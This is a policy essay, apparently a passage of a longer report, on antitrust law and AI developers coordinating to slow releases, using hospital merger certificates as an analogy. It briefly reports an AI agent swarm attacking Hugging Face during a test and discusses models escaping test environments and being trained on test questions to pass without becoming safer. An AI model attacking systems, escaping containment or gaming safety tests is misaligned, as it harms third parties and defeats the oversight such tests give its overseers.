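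If one AI developer tells a competitor how its model escaped, the competitor can fix the same flaw and still release its own model on schedule, so customers lose nothing. The FTC and the Justice Department similarly said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, their statement focused on technical information, not prices, output or strategic plans. An incident report could therefore raise antitrust concerns if it also revealed that the first developer had postponed a release, because the competitor would know it had less need to hurry.

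Common tests also let each developer choose its own release date. The main risk of these tests is to companies outside the agreement. As aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*, a developer that helps set a safety standard can influence when a rival's model meets it. If A and B designed the test around their own systems, a smaller developer might fail it for reasons unrelated to safety.

A common release threshold prevents developers from selling some models that customers would have bought. But developers still compete, because one whose model meets the threshold can release it while others are still working on theirs. In Holland & Knight's example, the developer of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate would have to obtain specified safety certifications before further development or release.

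A minimum safety standard can reduce safety if companies also agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they cooperated on emissions technology and then agreed to do no more than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department antitrust official, told the outlet that AI developers could face similar accusations if they jointly decided not to deploy safety measures. Developers would be safer with a minimum standard that left each free to do more.

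A joint delay most resembles an agreement to restrict output. In the example, customers would have had A's new model in March and a choice of two by May, but now they get neither until January. A no longer risks losing customers to B by waiting, and both companies can keep charging the same prices for their older models. Cartels raise their profits in much the same way by limiting production. A joint limit on the computing power used for training could have a similar effect, since it would restrict an input both companies need.

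The Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to safety as a defense in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that the association could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who argued that racing makes their products dangerous would be making a similar argument.

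David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. He avoids the engineers' mistake by claiming a benefit to competition. His argument would work best for a limited delay, for example if A and B were building a fix for a flaw in both their models and held the models back until they had tested it. It would be harder to apply to a general slowdown outside any joint project.

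John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks AI companies hurt their case by talking about a slowdown. He told Clubic that they could have emphasized joint safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow down from investing together in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. But describing an agreement differently would not help companies that had agreed on release dates.

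The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying ventures, and members that notify the government face lower damages if they lose an antitrust suit. A joint safety laboratory might qualify. Holland & Knight considers the Act only partial protection for agreements to slow development.

### Early calls for coordination

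The legal problem was known before 2026. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield discussed the tension between competition law and cooperation on AI in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the leading AI companies that working together would attract antitrust scrutiny. It also quotes OpenAI's promise in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does.

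In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised.

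The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed in July. It had 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees wrote that companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

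That request does not commit any company to a delay or ask for an antitrust exemption. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition, as hospitals did when they asked legislatures for COPA laws.

### Amodei's proposal

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast to control. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could cause enormous damage.

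Amodei wanted each leading developer to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing this unilaterally. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

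The outside evaluators raise little antitrust difficulty, because each company can admit them without consulting its competitors. The antitrust problem lies with the limits on progress. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support." Holland & Knight quotes a footnote that specifies "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions." According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), he also wrote that antitrust was a reason for the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions."

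Later reports disagree about how much protection the companies wanted. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for coordination on safety measures. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says Amodei requested a waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. On October 7, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Even a safety waiver that sounds narrow could cover a joint delay, the agreement that would affect customers most.

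OpenAI said it did not need a waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The talks had lasted several weeks, and the companies were reportedly also working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. OpenAI's position does not necessarily conflict with Amodei's, because the talks appeared to focus on safety cooperation, not on an agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg.

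Amodei preferred regulation to a voluntary agreement. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all leading American developers the most effective way to pace AI, because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. Regulation would also avoid much of the antitrust problem. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a city's rent ceilings against an antitrust challenge because the city had imposed them unilaterally, without any agreement among landlords. By the same reasoning, a law that ordered developers to wait until a set date would not require any agreement between them.

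In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the AI frontier. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a critical commentary in Hot Air, says in its summary that the government could block a model's release as well as its training or use inside the company.

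Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Section 1 does not apply when a company makes such a decision alone, because there is no agreement, but its competitors can keep going.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the executives as saying "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely."

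The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore keep its promises in its own way, without agreeing with the others on when to train or release a model. The signers also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. Those meetings carry more antitrust risk than the four layers of controls, because the standards could become common thresholds or the companies could start discussing release dates.

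The passages in The Tribune's report do not mention antitrust law, and the president's signature would not protect the companies if they went further. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price. They argued that federal officials knew about the program and went along with it, but the Supreme Court held that such informal approval gave them no immunity. State-action immunity could give a state-licensed agreement a stronger legal basis.

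### Federal officials and Congress

Current and former antitrust officials doubted that developers needed an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq. He worried that the leading companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told the companies, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," according to Townhall.

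Stanley Woodward, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law allowed some cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the division under President Biden, agreed that legitimate safety work needed no exemption, and argued that companies could make safe products without coordinating. Their reported remarks do not settle whether two developers could agree on a release date.

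The critics' concern about smaller companies has some basis. An audit costs a startup a larger share of its revenue than it costs Anthropic, and a freeze hurts a developer that is still catching up more than one that already has a popular model. But critics have to explain how one company could slow down without falling behind competitors that did not. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that developers have a strong reason to fix unsafe models themselves because consumers won't buy dangerous products, according to Clubic. His argument works better for faults that customers notice than for testing accidents that mainly harm other people, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

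The companies also lack general guidance, because the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. In early 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, but they had not issued one when aicentral described the process. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, proposed protecting research collaborations whose members hold no more than 25 percent of the market. The combined share of the largest AI developers would probably exceed that limit.

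The Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance, and companies can already request a business review, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Either would reduce the risk of a federal suit, but customers and competitors could still sue. A statutory exemption could prevent those suits too. Lawfare published an early argument for safety collaboration in March 2026, which aicentral reports proposed legislative protections.

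Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, made the most specific proposal in Congress, an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data from AI companies. Asianet Newsable reported that, according to Bloomberg's source, legislators had added it to the annual defense bill. The exemption was much narrower than a right to slow down together. In the earlier example, it would help A and B exchange incident reports, but it would not let them postpone their releases until January.

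### State laws

On September 4, 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI developers in a letter to work together (New York State Assembly, 2026). The lawmakers thought coordinated efforts to pace AI development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The legislators' letter gives the companies no antitrust protection, because individual legislators cannot make state policy by writing to companies. West Virginia's hospitals got their protection only after the legislature passed a law and state officials approved the merger under it.

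The state laws closest to licensing are Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September. To protect a joint delay from antitrust liability, a law would have to let competitors agree to limit development and put their agreement under active state supervision. Requiring each developer to pass an audit or obtain a certificate does not by itself allow developers to agree on when to train or release their models.

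## What the hospital record implies for AI safety agreements

No state seems to have certified an agreement among AI developers, so the effects of one have to be inferred from what happened to hospitals. Suppose again that developer A could release a better model in March and developer B in May. They agree to wait while an independent laboratory finishes common tests of whether a model can break into computer systems or escape from its test environment. The laboratory expects to finish at the end of August. From then on, each company may release its model once it passes. A state passes a law permitting such agreements, certifies this one for a year and supervises it.

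### Granting the certificate

In Terre Haute, FTC staff used cost reports to check whether the smaller hospital was really about to close. Chun and colleagues write that state officials sometimes use economic modeling to judge an application but more often rely on public comments and consultations.

A state would probably depend on A and B for information even more than on hospitals, because nobody publishes cost reports for unreleased AI models. Only A knows whether its model will really be ready in March. If A's engineers need until September anyway, A gives up nothing under the agreement, which stops B from overtaking it in May. Officials could discover this from schedules and test records that A wrote before the negotiations began, so the state's law would have to let them demand those documents.

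Applicants may also write the first draft of their own conditions, as the Terre Haute hospitals did. Anthropic has already shared a draft federal safety bill with members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. That threshold may be reasonable, but Anthropic proposed it and would have to obey it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver," according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

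AI developers could answer that, unlike hospitals, which ask for permission to earn more, A and B are asking for permission to give up sales. How much each gives up depends on who is ahead. Suppose A's new model would bring in an extra $100 million a month in March and April, before B catches up, and $40 million a month from May. B would lose $60 million a month to A in March and April, then earn an extra $40 million a month from its own new model. Waiting until September would cost A 2 × 100 + 4 × 40 = $360 million, but B only 4 × 40 − 2 × 60 = $40 million. A's willingness to wait is therefore fairly good evidence that it takes the danger seriously, while B's is much weaker evidence.

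### Writing the conditions

Chun and colleagues describe hospital certificates as incomplete contracts, because a state can't write a rule for every way a hospital might use its market power. They found lower prices but more deaths among heart patients after mergers under these certificates than after unregulated mergers. A safety agreement would be incomplete too, since the laboratory can test for only some of the ways a model might cause harm.

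The mechanism would be different because a safety test does not limit what A can charge. A closer parallel is Phoebe Putney, where death rates that counted toward a Medicare bonus began to recover while accidental injuries kept increasing. A has a limited number of safety engineers and loses sales every week its model fails the tests, so it would probably move some engineers from work on untested dangers to work on tested ones.

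People might still be safer overall. Suppose the chance of a serious accident in a year is 4 percent from the tested dangers and 2 percent from all others. If moving the engineers changes these figures to 2 and 3 percent, the total falls from 6 to 5 percent. Judged by the test results alone, the improvement would look twice as large as it was. If the untested risk rose to 5 percent instead, the total would be 7 percent, and the agreement would have made people less safe even though A passed every test.

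Better containment, built to pass the escape test, might also make a model easier to control in situations that nobody tested, which would reduce the untested risks too. The hospital studies don't show which effect would be larger for AI. The laboratory could look for both by running surprise tests on other dangers and publishing the results without setting a pass mark.

Customers could also pay more while both new models are on hold. The state could freeze prices for the old models, but A could get around the freeze in much the same way that hospitals get around price caps. If A keeps charging $20 a month but cuts the monthly allowance from 100 requests to 80, the price per request rises from 20 cents to 25.

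An exception for security work could give favored customers early access. In Project Glasswing, as aicentral describes it, consortium members get exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to search critical infrastructure for security flaws. Such a program may prevent serious attacks, but under a joint delay, its members' competitors could not buy a comparable model from anyone.

#### Models and partners outside the agreement

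Maine's price problem occurred at the MaineHealth hospital that the state had not capped. Similarly, a rule that covered only public release would still let A use its new model internally, including to build a more capable successor. Such a rule would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test.

An agreement could also fail to cover a developer's partners. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property through 2032, according to aicentral. An agreement that bound only OpenAI might leave Microsoft free to sell products based on the same technology.

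Closing these gaps with rules for internal use and for partners would restrict more activity, and those rules would be harder to check. A reasonable compromise would cover every model above a stated capability level, including models that partners sell, but restrict only what the tested dangers require. For example, a model might have to pass the escape test before A gives it internet access, even inside the company. The agreement would not need to cover A's research plans, customers or prices.

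### Measuring the results

Tennessee let Ballad earn most of its points without improving care. It then changed the scoring partway through a year without publishing the new baselines, and the Tennessee Department of Health wrote a narrative review of that year instead of scoring it. A state supervising A and B could also reward paperwork or replace one test with another whose results are not comparable.

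AI tests have to change more often than hospital measures, because a test that is hard for this year's models may be easy for next year's. The laboratory could run the old and new tests on the same model before switching, so that people can tell whether a better score came from a safer model or an easier test. Ballad's monitor did something similar when he compared the 2025 results with the old baselines.

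The hospital lesson about publishing the measures is harder to apply to AI, because a developer can train a model on published test questions until it passes without making it safer in other situations. The state could publish the scoring rules, the pass mark and the results for current models, while the laboratory kept the questions secret. But a smaller developer could not then check whether A and B had influenced the test to suit their own systems, so reviewers with no ties to either company would have to do so in private.

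Even a well-designed test cannot rule out small risks. If a model escaped in 1 of every 100 runs, a series of 300 runs would include no escapes only about 5 percent of the time. A series with no escapes is therefore good evidence that the risk is below 1 percent per run, as long as the model behaves the same way outside the laboratory. But customers may run a popular model millions of times a day, so a much smaller risk per run could still be unacceptable.

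### Supervising the delay

A state's AI supervisor could lose its funding, as West Virginia's hospital supervisor did, and would have to keep specialists whom A and B could pay much more. States also have little experience regulating AI safety. California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports took effect in January 2026, and Illinois will not begin annual audits until 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

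The state could not leave all of the supervision to the laboratory. In the North Carolina dental board case, the Supreme Court said that a state supervisor must review the substance of an anticompetitive decision and may not be an active competitor in the market. Under an AI safety agreement, that decision is how long to delay release, which depends on the tests. A state official would therefore have to approve the tests and any later changes. If a committee from the two companies could make the tests harder whenever neither was ready to release, the companies would control the length of their own delay and might lose their antitrust immunity.

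Chun and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on the immunity of hospital certificates, because states do not effectively oversee every relevant part of a hospital's behavior. The Court seems to require less than that, since active supervision concerns the anticompetitive conduct, not all of its effects. Still, a state that checked only the release dates would be more likely to satisfy the Court than to protect the public.

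A and B would be easier to supervise than Ballad in one way, because they would still be rivals. If A released a model early, B would notice and complain, whereas the two hospital systems that formed Ballad no longer have any reason to report each other. But A and B would be less likely to report conduct that benefits them both, such as making the tests too easy or raising prices for their old models, so the state's monitor should concentrate on that conduct.

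Outside auditors could help. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire them. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may be able to replace one who causes trouble, so the state would need its own monitor. The state could collect a year's supervision costs from A and B before the delay began and pay the monitor itself.

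Changes to the agreement also need supervision. South Carolina's health agency, for example, agreed to extend Prisma's certificate without public notice. If a change would lengthen the delay or weaken the tests, a state could require the same notice and findings as it did for the original certificate.

### Ending the certificate

Joseph Simons, then chairman of the FTC, told its 2019 workshop that too little was known about what happens when certificates go away, "as they almost surely do eventually." Mission and Benefis escaped supervision and kept the benefit, but A and B could not, because their immunity would end with the certificate. If they continued to delay releases by agreement, the FTC or the Justice Department could sue them without having to break up a company.

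A and B would therefore have more reason to lobby for renewal, perhaps with easier tests or a longer delay. They would probably act more like Ballad, with its repeated amendments, than like Mission, which campaigned for repeal. To prevent automatic renewals, the law could make the certificate expire on a fixed date and require a new application with new evidence.

Some effects could outlast the agreement. A and B would have learned about each other's plans, and antitrust law generally allows two companies to wait for each other if each decides to independently. Customers might also keep demanding that models pass the common tests, which could favor the companies that helped design those tests.

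The agreement could also end too soon. Unlike a hospital monopoly, which remains after its COPA ends, the protection from a joint delay lasts only as long as the agreement. If B withdrew in July, A would have less reason to wait, and both might release their models before the laboratory had finished testing them. A 30-day notice period would give the state time to respond, but customers would have to wait another month for the new models.

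The American Economic Liberties Project recommends that a state repealing its COPA law keep supervising hospitals that have already merged. In a joint delay, by contrast, the companies' promise to wait should end no later than the state's supervision, since otherwise they would be restricting competition without supervision.

### How AI agreements differ from hospital mergers

The precedent is less worrying for AI mainly because an agreement is easier to undo than a merger. If the state learned after three months that the tests were useless, it could revoke the certificate and let A and B release their models. Tennessee can't restore Ballad's two former systems so easily, as FTC directors reminded a state legislator in 2026. The threat of revocation would therefore be more credible for A and B, although it would not deter a company that already wanted to leave.

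The restraint also has a different purpose. Tennessee and Virginia accepted a monopoly in exchange for benefits that Ballad would provide over ten years. A joint delay may itself be the benefit, because it gives the laboratory time to find faults. The state can see at once whether the companies are waiting as promised.

This difference makes state-action immunity a better fit than an ordinary antitrust defense. The engineers who banned competitive bidding lost because they asked a court to accept that competition was harmful, a judgment that a legislature can make itself. But if A and B wait six months and fix nothing, customers lose six months of better products and nobody is safer. The state also can't shorten the delay without losing some of the benefit, whereas it can cap a merged hospital's prices without losing the savings from combining departments.

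#### National markets

A hospital certificate mostly affects people in or near the state that grants it, and many of them can vote against the officials responsible. A and B have customers throughout the country, so the licensing state's residents would bear only a small part of the harm from a bad decision. That makes the precedent more worrying, because political accountability is one of the main justifications for state-action immunity.

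Effects outside the state would not necessarily defeat the immunity. Most of the raisins in *Parker v. Brown* went to buyers outside California, and the Supreme Court still upheld the program. But the immunity applies only to federal antitrust law, so another state's attorney general might sue under that state's law, and the European Commission would not have to respect the certificate.

A developer outside the agreement could also make the delay less useful. If developer C released an equally capable model in June, customers would have an alternative to A and B, but the danger would arrive anyway. Adding C to the agreement would increase both the safety benefit and the harm to competition. Hospital certificates rarely raise this problem, since most have allowed mergers between the only two general hospitals in a town.

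#### Fast changes and rare accidents

AI may change too quickly for the kind of supervision that hospitals receive. Holland & Knight summarizes Amodei's concern that companies' use of AI to build AI has begun to shorten the time between generations of models. Tennessee published its findings on Ballad's fiscal 2025 about ten months after the year ended. On that schedule, the state would report on A and B's one-year certificate about ten months after it expired. One advantage of fast change is that a lead gained during the delay may not last as long as a hospital monopoly.

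Harm from AI is also harder to count. Hospitals treat enough patients for economists to compare death rates, yet Chun and colleagues still could not clearly distinguish the overall rates after regulated mergers from those after unregulated ones. According to Baker Botts, the leading AI companies' recent incident reports include no widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. With no such harm reported, it is hard to tell whether an agreement has prevented any.

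Suppose five developers each have a 5 percent chance of a serious accident every year, and an agreement might cut that chance in half. If the accidents are independent, the chances of getting through four years without one are:

| Effect of the agreement | Annual risk per developer | Chance of no accident in four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| Halves the risk | 2.5% | 60% |

After four years without an accident, someone who began by thinking the two possibilities were equally likely would put the chance that the agreement worked at only about 63 percent. A state can't wait for this kind of record to give a clear result. It would learn more from near misses, such as attempted escapes, because they happen more often. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law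 Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. But such counts can mislead, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more.

A joint delay is therefore less likely than a hospital COPA to permanently damage competition, but it is harder to know whether the delay achieves its purpose. A state could reasonably allow a short trial, but it would have much less reason to make the arrangement permanent just because nothing had gone wrong.

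### Design choices for a state certificate

The hospital evidence supports some safeguards better than others:

| Design choice | Hospital evidence | Support for using it with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Let officials demand internal documents before approval | The accounts that FTC staff checked in Terre Haute | Moderate; the need is clear, but this is one case |
| Cover all relevant models, but restrict as little as possible | Price increases at MaineHealth's uncapped hospital | Moderate for full coverage; weak for a narrow restriction |
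| Limit the certificate to months, with a new application to renew it | Price increases when hospital supervision ended | Weak from hospitals; the main reason is that A and B stay separate |
| Collect money for an independent monitor in advance | Budget cuts in West Virginia and South Carolina | Strong evidence that budgets are at risk; weak evidence that more money improves results |
| Publish baselines and pass marks before the delay begins | Ballad's new scoring system | Strong for making results understandable; unknown effect on behavior |
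| Monitor untested risks, prices and access | Injuries at Phoebe Putney and deaths after COPA mergers | Moderate; the hospital studies disagree about which harms increase |
| Set the exit rules in advance | Price increases after three certificates ended | Strong for mergers; moderate for agreements |

A short term would often be a mistake for a hospital merger, because the merged hospital keeps its market power after state supervision ends. But A and B would go back to competing when their certificate expired, so a short term would limit the harm from a bad decision. Six months might be enough if the laboratory's schedule is realistic. If the tests were late, the companies would have to explain why before the state allowed a longer delay.

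Support for a narrow restriction comes mostly from antitrust law. Mondaq advises companies to define a safety collaboration narrowly, limit the exchange of competitively sensitive information, keep making decisions independently and consider whether the project might exclude competitors. This is sensible legal advice, but the hospital studies do not test it, because they do not compare narrow certificates with broad ones.

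Nobody has shown that a larger supervision budget leads to better results either. Fuse Brown found that North Carolina provided fewer resources for public oversight of Mission than Tennessee and Virginia did for Ballad, but no published price estimate for Ballad exists to compare with Mission's. Mission also passed its monitor's checks while raising its prices, so a well-funded monitor would not have been enough without better conditions. A state should protect the monitor's budget, but it should first decide what the monitor needs to measure.

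The exit rules for A and B could be simple. The law could set an expiration date, require notice before either company withdrew, and end the promise to wait if the state stopped supervising it. It could also require both companies to delete confidential information about each other's release plans. The hospital record doesn't directly test any of these rules, because states were trying to control a monopoly that would remain.

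### Coordinating without immunity

A and B could do much of this without a certificate. They could share incident reports, jointly pay for the common tests and publish the results, while each decided alone when to release its model. This would avoid most of the antitrust risk and the cost of state supervision. But A might still release its model in March for fear of losing customers to B, so the companies need immunity mainly for the promise to wait.

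Federal guidance or a Justice Department business review could reduce the uncertainty at a lower cost than a state certificate, though neither would stop private suits. Mondaq notes that the government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity may not resolve questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Agencies can withdraw guidance, too. FTC staff argued in their 2022 paper that hospitals did not need special protection for legitimate collaboration, citing policy statements from 1996 and 2011. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew those statements in 2023. A statute would be more durable, although legislatures have also reversed their decisions on hospital certificates.

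Governments could instead require the tests by law. Hashim and colleagues describe three federal proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a license before release. A and B would then need no agreement, and C would also have to wait for a license.

Licensing would still have the other problems in the hospital record. Developers would supply much of the evidence, and the regulator could lose staff or measure the wrong things. But officials would not have to decide which competitors may make agreements. That makes licensing a better choice than a certificate for two companies when every leading developer could create the danger.

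Congress may not pass AI safety legislation soon. The National Law Review expects such legislation to gain momentum after the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections, but says vetoes, the Senate filibuster and disagreements among Democrats could still block it. It also says Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) suggests that states may move faster.

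A state could require the same tests of any developer that sells a powerful model there. Developers might challenge such a law as an attempt to regulate business in the rest of the country. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules for pork sold in the state, even though farmers elsewhere raised most of the pigs. A testing law that applied equally to developers inside and outside the state would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving, though developers could still raise other constitutional objections.
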